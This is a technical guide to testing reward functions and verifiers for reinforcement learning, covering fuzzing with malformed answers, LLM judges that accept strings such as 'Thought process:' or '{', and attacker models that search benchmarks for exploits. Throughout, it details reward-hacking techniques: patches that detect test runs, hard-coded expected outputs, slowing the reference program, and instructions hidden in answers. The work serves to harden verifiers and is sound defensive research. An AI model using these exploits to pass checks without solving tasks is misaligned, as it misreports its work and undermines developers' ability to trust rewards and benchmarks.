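Most designers test a reward by training a policy on it, watching what the policy does, adjusting the reward's weights and repeating. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. In a survey of 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward.

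One study asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

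Even here, 53% of the participants submitted rewards whose best policy failed the task for at least one placement of food and water. Most of the rewards worked when the two were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. As with the roundabout reward, the usual mistake was to judge how good each state was by itself without considering how the rewards would add up over time.

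One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, +0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and +1 for neither. Each number seems reasonable, but under this reward an agent that never eats can outscore one that alternates between food and water. With food and water nine steps apart, the alternating agent eats for about ten steps until it gets thirsty (+10), walks to the water hungry and thirsty (−9), then drinks and walks back hungry (+2.7). It earns roughly 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and never eats averages 0.17 per step, even if it is thirsty a tenth of the time. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking.

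Trial and error also confuses the quality of the reward with the effects of the learning algorithm. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four-number reward and ranked the versions by how well the agents did the real task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07). Changing the learning rate had nearly the same effect.

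Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked for at least the easier placements, 15 had already tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One of them abandoned a reward that led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over a training run and submitted one that led to about 1,000. A ranking test doesn't depend on the learning rate or the algorithm, so it can reject a bad reward without rejecting a good one that trained poorly.

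Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers can use it to tune shaping that they keep separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the solution, not the task. They can also change the true reward if a policy's behavior teaches them something new about what they want. After such a change, the developer can turn the bad behavior that prompted it into a permanent test. The developer edits the recorded attempt just enough to remove the bad behavior, then checks that the edited version scores higher than the original.

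Language models now do much of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a run in which a model wrote eight rewards for a robot that had to press a button. The policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time, and the model then revised the best reward. This kind of search selects rewards by benchmark score, so any fault in the benchmark affects which rewards it selects. On tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available score, and two of the paper's authors judged all nine unnatural.

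The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies. This comparison requires no training, so the benchmark's designers could have made it before releasing the reward.

People can't always rank outcomes correctly, though. The two raters agreed well on whether a policy had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). On the care-robot tasks, their ratings of completion matched the benchmark score only weakly, probably because video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. Someone who ranks two attempts at scratching an arm should therefore see the measured force as well as the video.

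## Feeding the verifier malformed and empty answers

A verifier can accept every correct answer in its tests and still give full reward to an empty string. Policies also produce a lot of text that a benchmark's developers didn't anticipate, such as answers cut off at the length limit or two final answers in a row. A developer can test for these failures by collecting degenerate outputs, deciding what reward each should get, and running them all through the complete reward code.

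### Building the set

Most items in the set are damaged versions of real answers. The examples in the table come from three tasks: the marble question, whose answer is 1/2; a tool call (a request for an action, written as named fields) that should email Ana; and a Python function that should return 120 for the factorial of 5.

| Kind of output | Example | Label | Likely fault if the verdict differs |
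|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing, a blank space or `\boxed{}` | Wrong | A missing answer counts as a match |
| Truncated | `\boxed{1/2` where the text breaks off | Wrong | The parser completes the answer |
| Contradictory | `\boxed{2/3}`, then `\boxed{1/2}` | Wrong | Any matching box is enough |
| Right answer in the wrong place | 1/2 in the reasoning, then `\boxed{2/3}` | Wrong | The code searches the whole text |
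| Several answers | `\boxed{1/2, 1/3, 2/3}` | Wrong | One match in a list is enough |
| Duplicate fields | Two recipient fields, Ben and Ana | Wrong | The parser silently keeps one of them |
| Printed text | A function that prints 120 and returns nothing | Wrong | The code reads the screen output |
| Bare claim of success | "The answer is correct." | Wrong | A judge model believes the claim |
| Short but correct | `\boxed{1/2}` with no reasoning | Correct | The code rejects short answers |
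| Correct after a slip | An arithmetic error, then `\boxed{1/2}` | Correct | A judge model grades the reasoning |

The two correct outputs are there because a verifier that rejects everything would pass the other eight tests.

The right label can depend on the prompt. "The chance is 1/2", with no box, is wrong only if the prompt requires a box. The contradictory answer is wrong only if the prompt asks for a single final answer, but a verifier that reads the last box will accept it either way. Developers should decide on these labels before they see any results.

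A short script can apply each kind of damage to hundreds of tasks, using the answer key to find which value to misplace or duplicate. The script should also record crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. A program that loops forever should score zero without stopping the training run.

Open-ended tasks such as essays need different test outputs, because they have no final answer that could be put in the wrong place. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list self-praise and a flattering tone among the tricks that policies have used on judges that follow written criteria. A developer can add a sentence of self-praise to an ordinary answer and check that its score doesn't rise. Wang and colleagues planted such a bias on purpose by giving a small model a bonus for praising itself while it trained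 on medical questions. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

### Ray's fuzzing study

Fuzzing is automatic testing in which a program generates many odd inputs and records how the software handles them. Ray fuzzed verifiers for simple arithmetic, tool calls and short Python functions. The generator altered answers in fixed ways, so each output was already labelled. For each kind of task, Ray ran a strict verifier and a deliberately faulty, loose one on the same outputs. An output that only the loose verifier accepts points to a particular bug.

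Over ten runs with different random samples, the loose verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict verifiers accepted none. Ray also fixed each loose verifier one bug at a time.

| Verifier | Bug removed at this step | Wrong outputs still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | None yet | 100 of 120 |
| | Takes a number from anywhere, with no final-answer marker | 28 |
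| | Ignores conflicting final answers | 28 |
| | Accepts nearby values | 0 |
| Tool calls | None yet | 437 of 500 |
| | Ignores the tool's name | 374 |
| | Ignores the values in the fields | 187 |
| | Allows unexpected fields | 124 |
| | Allows duplicate fields | 62 |
| | Picks the call out of surrounding text | 0 |
| Programs | None yet | 55 of 100 |
| | Counts printed text as a result | 26 |
| | Runs only the tests that the policy can see | 0 |
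| | Ignores the function's name | 0 |
| | Has no time limit | 0 |

For arithmetic, requiring a marker such as "Final answer:" removed 72 of the 100 wrong acceptances. The check for conflicting answers removed none, probably because the marker rule had already caught those outputs. The remaining 28 disappeared when Ray tightened the numerical tolerance, so they were presumably close to the correct answer. A fix that removes nothing may still be necessary, since it might have caught many outputs if it had been applied first.

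The tool-call figures show how much these rates depend on the mix of test outputs. Ray lists eight kinds of damage, and every drop is close to a multiple of 62.5, one-eighth of 500. Each fix therefore probably caught one or more whole kinds, and the rate was 87% mostly because about seven of the eight got through. Adding a ninth kind that the loose verifier rejects would lower the rate without improving the verifier, so a count for each kind of output is more useful than the total.

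When Ray rewrote the outputs to look different but rely on the same bugs, about as many got past the loose verifiers as before. In 94 of 100 trial-and-error searches on arithmetic, each using a fixed list of templates, an exploit was found within two queries to the loose verifier. Random picks would do equally well if about three-quarters of the templates were exploits, so this result is weak evidence of how quickly a policy would find one.

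The study shows that fuzzing detects bugs that somebody has planted in toy tasks. It doesn't show how common such bugs are in real reward code. One person wrote the bugs, the strict verifiers and the test outputs, so it isn't surprising that the strict verifiers made no false acceptances. And since all the tool calls and programs in the main test were wrong, a verifier that rejected everything would have done just as well on them. (In a separate test with 4 correct programs and 16 wrong ones, the strict verifier did accept exactly the correct four, while the loose one accepted all 20.)

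### Acceptance and coverage

Ray also ran some of the outputs through three existing open-source validators. Hugging Face's math-verify library and a final-answer checker based on the algebra library SymPy both check mathematics. The third, jsonschema, checks whether structured data has the required fields and types.

| Validator | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | All outputs accepted | All outputs parsed |
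|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| SymPy checker | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | No correct outputs in the set | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

All ten of math-verify's false positives contained the right value in ordinary prose, without the marker that Ray's rules required. A project that doesn't require a marker would label the same outputs correct. The library and Ray's rules define an answer differently, and a developer has to resolve that difference before using the library as a reward.

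None of the 80 outputs parsed, so the jsonschema validator never checked a field. Its result would look perfect in a report that gave only the false-positive rate. Standard parsers accept unexpected fields, so if any of the 80 outputs had one, the fault may lie in how the test passed those outputs to the validator. Either way, the test doesn't show whether jsonschema would reject a well-formed call with the wrong contents.

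Two more figures prevent this mistake. Acceptance is the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts, and coverage is the share that it manages to parse. If W outputs are wrong and U of those fail to parse, only W − U of them test the comparison itself:

false-positive rate among parsed outputs = wrong outputs accepted / (W − U)

For jsonschema the denominator is 80 − 80 = 0, so it has no rate. Math-verify accepted all 40 correct outputs, so the ten that failed to parse were all wrong. Excluding them leaves 50 wrong outputs and raises its rate from 17% to 20%. By the same reasoning, the SymPy checker's clean record covers 36 wrong outputs instead of 60.

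The acceptance rate helps detect a verifier that accepts wrong answers. A verifier that accepts everything has no false negatives and may have full coverage, but its acceptance rate is 100% even on a set where only 40% of the outputs are correct. Developers should therefore report false positives together with acceptance and coverage. For structured data, Ray recommends counting four results separately: outputs that fail to parse, have the wrong structure, have the wrong contents, or are accepted.

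### Judges that accept a colon

A judge model will return a verdict on almost any text, but it may mark a response correct even when the response contains no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this problem came to light when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had 7 billion parameters, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and the judge marked about 90% of its responses correct.

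The researchers then gave twelve judges ten strings: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. Each time, the judge saw a question, its reference answer and one of the strings as the response. The roughly 18,000 questions came from five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. The table gives the false-positive rates for nine of the judges.

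| Judge | Average rate | Highest rate for one string on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to check answers) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained to check answers) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (trained to resist such strings) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

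This test needs more than one string, because a verifier can reject one and accept another. On 933 competition problems, General-Verifier never accepted a period but accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time. Even close agreement with people on real responses, such as Qwen2.5-72B's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), doesn't guarantee that a verifier will reject malformed or empty answers.

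*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 kinds of deceptive answer on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 44% of lone symbols and 78% of answers that merely claimed to be correct and gave a vague reason. When the reference answer was 0.3 and the response was a single character such as "{", one judge wrote that the response was a set containing only 0.3, then concluded that such a set is equivalent to the number.

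Huang and colleagues had trained that judge themselves. Training raised its precision on hard but ordinary answers from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. It also raised the judge's average acceptance of deceptive answers from 12% to 19%. A team that picks its judge by accuracy alone could therefore pick one that is easier to fool.

The two studies seem to disagree about Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted only 0.4% of lone symbols in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The prompt may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues describe a prompt for untrained judges that leaves out the question and tells the judge to reject nonsense, but they don't make clear whether they used it in this test. Zhao and colleagues included the question. When they removed it, the same judge's average acceptance rate on school word problems fell from 87.6% to zero. They suspect that large judges solve the question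 themselves and compare their solution with the reference, ignoring the response. Developers should therefore test the judge with the exact prompt that training will use.

Averages over a group of similar strings can also mislead. The judge that Huang and colleagues trained accepted about 30% of lone symbols overall, but Lyu and colleagues found that it accepted "{" on 63% of the same problems. They also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge released in 2026. Of 14 strings, it accepted essentially one. That is a large improvement on the older judges, but a policy needs only one string that works. (Which accepted string a policy will learn also depends on how often it writes each one.)

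### Proposed fixes for judges

Omitting the question is the easiest fix, and it works well in mathematics. It is less reliable elsewhere because a judge often needs the question to decide whether two descriptive answers mean the same thing. On a set of general reasoning questions, omitting the question lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate only from 62% to 50%.

Having the judge reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts does not reliably stop it from accepting bad answers. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 51% to 5% on one general benchmark, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 88% on the school word problems.

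Zhao and colleagues also retrained a judge, Master-RM-7B. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences, labeled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A typical truncated solution says only that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average. None of the ten test strings appeared among the new examples, so memorization doesn't explain the judge's low rates in the table. Its agreement with people stayed high, at 0.90. However, Multi-sub RM, trained from the same model on only the ordinary examples, had already reached 1.1%. Adding the truncated solutions mainly removed the weak spots that Multi-sub RM still had, such as an 11% rate for "Thought process:" on general reasoning.

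Huang and colleagues recommend judges trained to give a verdict directly, without written reasoning. Two versions of one such judge, xVerify, accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of the deceptive answers. When the researchers used the larger version in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those from GPT-4o, the reference. They argue that written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more opportunity to steer the verdict. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' prompt for LLaMA3-70B also allowed only a yes or a no, and that judge did worst of all, so training on labeled verdicts probably matters more than omitting the reasoning.

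A popular design runs a rule-based verifier first and sends only the answers it rejects to the judge. In tests by Huang and colleagues, this recovered many correct answers. But it doesn't protect against degenerate strings. The rules always reject "{", so it always goes to the judge, and the combination accepts it as often as the judge alone would.

Blocking known strings before they reach the judge helps only until the policy finds a similar one. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of sentences for ones close in meaning to their original strings. GPT-4o accepted one of them, "Let's do this step by step.", on 50% of the school word problems, nearly as often as it accepted the original phrase.

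### How strict to be

Almost every fix can also reject correct work. The final fix for tool calls accepts only the call itself, so it would reject a correct call preceded by a polite sentence. A tight numerical tolerance rejects 0.333 when the key contains 1/3. Ray's tool-call set had no correct outputs, so it couldn't reveal wrongful rejections. After each fix, developers should rerun both the degenerate outputs and the correct rewrites used to test for false negatives, and count how many verdicts change in each set.

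Some strictness has no benefit. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics verifier for which spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it should have handled. Ignoring extra spaces would recover many of those answers without giving a policy anything to exploit. Accepting a number from anywhere in the text is much more dangerous, because a policy can then list many values and be rewarded if one is correct.

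The measure J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, can hide this difference. Gupta and Joshi report one verifier that accepts 2.0% of wrong answers and rejects 39.2% of correct ones, and another that accepts 33.6% and rejects 16.2%. Their J values are 0.59 and 0.50, although the two measurements come from different test sets. As long as the first verifier doesn't reject whole categories of correct answers, it is usually the safer reward, because policies can learn to trigger false positives. If the errors were random, the two verifiers would be nearly interchangeable.

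Replacing a judge with strict rules isn't always practical. On VerifyBench, a set of answers with human-checked labels, Zhao and colleagues found that the rule-based math-verify was right 67% of the time, while Master-RM-7B, a judge model, was right 94% of the time. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with the two kinds of verifier and found that a strong judge matters more when answers are harder to check. Rules are probably enough for whole-number answers, but for formulas or written explanations a team may have to use a judge and put more effort into testing it.

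Format rules do the least harm when the prompt states them and the starting policy can already follow them. Suppose a policy solves 10% of problems but boxes only 2% of its answers, independently of whether they are correct. Without a box rule, a group of eight answers contains at least one rewarded answer 57% of the time. With the rule, this falls to 1.6%, and the policy gets almost no reward to learn from. A clearer instruction, or a short period of fine-tuning on boxed answers, should come before the stricter rule.

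## Using a model to search for exploits before training

A list of malformed answers contains only the tricks that its author thought of. To find others, a developer can give the tasks to a capable language model, called the attacker, and ask it for outputs that pass the verifier without solving the task. The developer runs each output through the real verifier, then compares those that pass with the reference solution. This comparison keeps correct answers out of the count of exploits, since the attacker sometimes solves the task.

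Rajan followed this procedure on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the attacker received the bug report, the tests that a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labeled as the answer it must not give. It proposed up to three patches and rated its confidence in each. Rajan then ran the patches rated at least 7 out of 10 in the benchmark's test environment.

First, a program compares the text of each patch with the reference patch, ignoring spaces and comments, and sets aside exact matches. For the remaining patches, a second model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the bug report describes. The script runs twice on the reference, to drop inputs whose results vary, and once on each patch. A patch counts as an exploit if its result differs from the reference's on any remaining input.

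Suppose the task is to write a factorial function for non-negative integers, and the tests check only 3 and 5. The attacker submits two patches that pass. Patch A hard-codes the answers for 3 and 5 and returns 0 for everything else. Patch B multiplies the numbers from 1 to n in a loop.

| Input | Does the task cover it? | Reference | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 24 | 0 | 24 |
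| 6 | Yes | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| −1 | No | Error | 0 | 1 |

Patch A is wrong. Patch B may be a valid solution, because it differs from the reference only where the task gives no instruction. Rajan reports both the count of all differences, which includes both patches, and the count of differences on cases that the task covers, which includes only A.

### Rates for two attackers

| Attacker | Could it see part of the reference? | Tasks that accept a differing patch | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the bug report |
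|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Sonnet 4 wrote 25 patches that passed the tests, across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only patches that passed were the correct fix, so counting every task with a passing patch as exploited would have given a rate of 28.6% instead of 22.4%. The exploits included patches that detect when a test is running and behave correctly only then, and patches that return the exact value the test expects.

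The comparison matters even more when the attacker can't see the reference. In that setting, 28 of the 91 passing patches (31%) were the correct fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the attacker could see the reference and avoid it. The attacker described one of these correct fixes as a "minimal true fix". When a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes is often the right one. The attacker may also have reproduced some fixes from its training data, since SWE-bench Verified is public.

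Rajan read the first attacker's passing patches. Counting only those that look like deliberate hacks lowers its rate to 16.3%. Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5. The tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so these rates may not hold for the whole benchmark.

A policy in training normally can't see the reference, so the bottom row is closest to training conditions, though even there the attacker could read the tests. The method in the middle row is better for finding faults to repair, because an attacker that knows the answer wastes fewer attempts looking for it.

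### What a failed search shows

The tests were the same in every row of the table, and only the attacker and what it could see changed. A hackability rate, the share of tasks on which an attack succeeds, therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on the number of attempts. Sonnet 5.5 broke 28, 29 and 28 tasks in its three runs, but 35 different tasks across all three. A rate means little without the attacker's name, what it could see, how many times it tried, and what counted as an exploit.

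For the same reason, finding no exploit is weak evidence that a task has none. If an attacker fails in three independent attempts, its true success rate on that task could still be as high as 63%, by the formula used earlier for trivial policies. Getting this limit below 5% takes 59 failed attempts, and the limit applies only to that attacker with that prompt. A policy makes far more attempts during training, and the reward reinforces whatever passes.

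*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from KernelBench, which rewards programs for running faster than a reference program on a graphics processor. One exploit slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up the submitted one. A strong model that couldn't read the verifier's code didn't find this exploit in 49 attempts, while a weaker model that could read the code found it twice.

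Other checks can find faults that a search misses. In Terminal-Bench-Science, an agent spent up to an hour attacking each task and passed none of the 61 it finished. Rajan damaged reference outputs and found that four of those 61 tasks had loose verifiers.

A successful search gives much firmer information, even with few attempts. Rajan attacked newer benchmarks with Sonnet 5.5, usually making one attempt with the tests hidden and one with them visible. The model broke 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but the comparison didn't establish whether it was correct, so the model broke between 23% and 58% of the sample. It also broke 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1.

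Confirming an audit requires running the exploits, even though it would take less work to check whether models score higher on the tasks it flags. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, models solved the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But flagging every task that Sonnet 5.5 passed, with or without an exploit, gives nearly the same gap, 27.1 points. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy the tasks are to pass.

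### Wrong patches in released training data

The same comparison works on outputs that nobody wrote as attacks. Developers often train a model on another model's attempts, keeping only those that pass the tests, which makes the tests a kind of reward. Rajan examined 5,016 such attempts from SWE-smith, a public collection used to train the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. The check covered one patch per task in 12 software projects, limited to patches whose text differed from the reference, and gave a clear result for 873.

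| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% | Running the code |
| Differs on a case in the bug report | 169 | 19.4% | Running the code; a model chose and labeled the inputs |
| Is a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% | A model that reviewed the 169 |

The 19.4% is an upper bound on the wrong fixes that these inputs could reveal, because it includes harmless differences such as the order of results or the format of a message. Inputs that the script didn't try could reveal more wrong fixes. The 6.9% is an estimate that depends on a model's judgment. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 patches wrong, which puts the rate at 6.4% if both must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labeled any of these cases, and the same family of models wrote the scripts and did all the reviews, so the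 reviewers could make the same mistakes.

Some of the wrong fixes include special handling for the test's inputs. Others are incomplete, like a patch that loads 400 of the 589 components it should. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch follows the bug report more closely than the reference does, so the fault is in the task. R2E-Gym, a second public training set, gave similar figures, with an upper bound of 16.7% and a model-reviewed estimate of 5.4%.

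These audits were cheap, so a team about to pay for a training run has little reason to skip them. The attacks and comparisons on SWE-bench Verified cost $14.36 in model fees. The comparison scripts cost $45.88 for SWE-smith, or about five cents per patch, and $26.75 for R2E-Gym. Running the code also took a few hours of computing.

### Repairing a task after an exploit

The usual repair is to add a test that passes on the reference and fails on the exploit, and a developer can check both by running it. Of Rajan's model-written repair tests with a clear result, 61.9% failed on the reference because of ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import or an assertion that reversed the documented behavior.

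A judge model could not replace running the tests. Across all four versions of the repair process, only 31 of the 61 approvals that Rajan could settle by execution were right. In the version that didn't first run the tests on the reference, the judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

Rajan's code also had two faults that raised no error. The repair program looked up exploits by their position in a file, and a later experiment had overwritten that file, so in three of the four versions the tests targeted mostly the wrong exploits. Another script applied the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Both faults affected the first published results, which listed nine of 11 tasks as repaired. Audit code should therefore stop when a patch doesn't apply completely, and it should store each exploit with the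 result it produced.

The process works much better with both runs. After a second pass over SWE-smith, Rajan had 324 fixes that a model had confirmed were wrong, and produced a working test for 290 of them.

A test can meet both conditions and still be too narrow, like the Pylint test that required a particular function name. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by writing tests from the task's instructions and using the reference only to check them. A second model then checks each test against the instructions alone and rejects any that requires something they don't. This process found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five programming benchmarks violated a requirement.

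Their results also show the limits of strengthening tests before seeing any attempts. On three of the benchmarks, tests written from the tasks alone caught only 13.4% of the attempts that the full process rejected. Examining up to three sampled attempts per task, and running the resulting tests on all the others, raised this to 72.4%, at 15% of the full cost. However, the full process had accepted about half of the attempts that this shorter process rejected. A developer can get attempts before training by sampling the starting policy.

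### Attacks on the test machinery

Some exploits target the software that scores a task rather than the task itself, as with the replaceable tests in SWE-Lancer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a tool that searches for these exploits. It first maps how a benchmark runs and where the scoring code reads anything the agent can change. It then scans for eight kinds of flaw, including answers left where the agent can read them, scoring code that shares an environment with the agent, and judges that follow instructions hidden in an answer. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point.

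BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. Its exploits got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. One fault in shared scoring code can expose every task at once, so the search for exploits should come before any work on individual tasks. Repeated rounds of attack and repair lowered the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks. The researchers chose those four because they had no fatal design flaws, so other benchmarks may need a redesign first.

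### A loop of attack and repair

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automate the whole cycle for command-line tasks. They first used three strong models, which couldn't read the verifiers, to search for exploits in 1,860 tasks, and found them in 409 (22%). A judge model separated exploits from honest solutions. The researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no mistakes.

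That share is somewhat uncertain because the count of exploitable tasks varies between papers. In June, Zhong and colleagues reported 323 exploitable tasks out of 1,968, or 16%, and an April dataset, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), has 331. All three papers give the same total of 3,632 successful exploit attempts, so the difference probably comes from how they count tasks.

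The loop starts by moving the verifier into a separate environment. Only files on an approved list, such as the program that the task asks for, pass from the agent's environment to the verifier's. Then an attacker that can read the verifier looks for an exploit, and a second model, the fixer, changes the verifier or the list to block it. The loop accepts a repair only if it passes three checks:

1. A reviewing model confirms that the repair hasn't weakened the tests or changed the task.
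2. All the stored correct solutions still pass.
3. A model that sees only the original instructions can still solve the task.

The attacker then tries to break the repaired version. The cycle continues for up to 15 rounds and can end early if three attacks in a row fail.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, ran the loop on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench. The table gives the share of attempts in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, then managed to exploit the result.

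| State of the tasks | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the verifier's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Verifier moved to its own environment | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation and the first two rounds produced most of the improvement against attackers that couldn't read the verifier, and the repairs barely affected honest attempts. But when given the verifier's code, Opus 5 could still break 71.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. This is a harsher test than most training runs, where the policy never sees the code. However, a policy can learn something about the verifier from the reward it gets after each attempt.

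The 102 tasks were ones Luna could both solve and exploit, so the rates don't describe Terminal-Bench as a whole. A judge model also decided which of Opus 5's passes were exploits, so the exact percentages depend on that judge, though the large drop is probably real.

Letting the loop's attacker read the verifier helped a lot. When it couldn't, Opus 5's final success rate was 25.8% without access to the verifier's code and 91.2% with access. Repeating the search after each repair also helped. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 exploits per task in advance and repaired the task once, under the same checks, the rates were 24.5% and 83.3%.

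Without the three checks, the verifier looked even safer, with attack rates of 7.5% and 57.5%, but honest success fell to 71.2%. The fresh solution in the third check catches errors that stored solutions miss. On one task, a repair passed all 11 stored solutions but left a file off the approved list. A new solution needed that file and failed, so the loop sent the repair back.

On KernelBench, the June version of the loop checked repairs only against the reference, which didn't use the standard method for loading custom code that the task instructions recommend. The fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. The resulting verifier stopped every attack in the evaluation but also rejected every honest solution. Relaxing two of the defenses restored the honest success rate to 98% without letting any of those attacks succeed.

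The October loop cost about $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, not counting some of the judging. It labels a task robust when its attacker can't find any more exploits, but a different attacker may still find one. After the loop had labeled one KernelBench task robust, Opus 5 found a way to move the computation to hardware that the timer didn't measure.

### Deciding whether a pass is an exploit

Every rate in this section depends on someone or something deciding which passes are wrong.

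| Method | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | A reference solution exists, and both it and the output can run on the same inputs | Shows a difference but not whether the difference matters |
| Judge model | Almost always | Can be wrong, or believe a misleading account |
| Human review | For small samples and disputed cases | Slow, and people can't always tell |

Execution should come first where possible, because it settles factual questions such as whether a test blocks an exploit, but it can't settle what a task requires. On the DeepSWE benchmark, for example, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts they checked, while Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344, or 0.9%. Yet 542 of Rajan's patches, or 40%, gave a different result from the reference on a stated requirement. Two models both judged 47 of these wrong, and a stricter model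 review confirmed 12 of those. The two studies used different attempts, so the comparison is rough, but the gap seems to come mainly from how strictly each study judged the differences.

People may not be able to resolve such cases either. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of differing patches as incorrect and couldn't judge most of the others. Human review is most useful for a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including outputs it called correct, and for cases where two judges disagree.

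Many command-line tasks have no single correct end state, so a judge has to read the record of the attempt. In a test by Bercovich and colleagues, a judge that saw the agent's written reasoning ranked a randomly chosen exploit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest attempt 97% of the time. Without the reasoning, this fell to 92%. A judge that works well on agents that write out their reasoning may therefore miss more exploits by agents that don't.

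Developers can measure such misses by planting weaknesses. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known exploits to ordinary tasks, along with code that records whenever an agent uses one. This code detects use of the planted exploits exactly and without a judge, so its records could be used to score a judge. The records cover only the planted exploits.

For a few tasks, inspecting the result can't show whether the agent did what was asked. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, ordinary deletion leaves the same traces, so the developer has to redesign the environment or drop the task.

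Some developers also check for exploits during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each submitted patch in a separate environment and having a judge model examine every patch that passed. If the judge found a successful exploit, the patch earned zero reward. The judge is therefore part of the reward code and needs the same tests for false positives and false negatives as any other verifier.

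## Predicting which flaws training will exploit

A search for exploits can turn up dozens of flaws without showing which ones matter. Training can reinforce only outputs that the policy produces. If a judge model always accepts "{" as an answer but the policy never writes a lone bracket, the flaw does no harm. An exploit that works only half the time can matter far more if it already appears in one out of fifty of the policy's answers.

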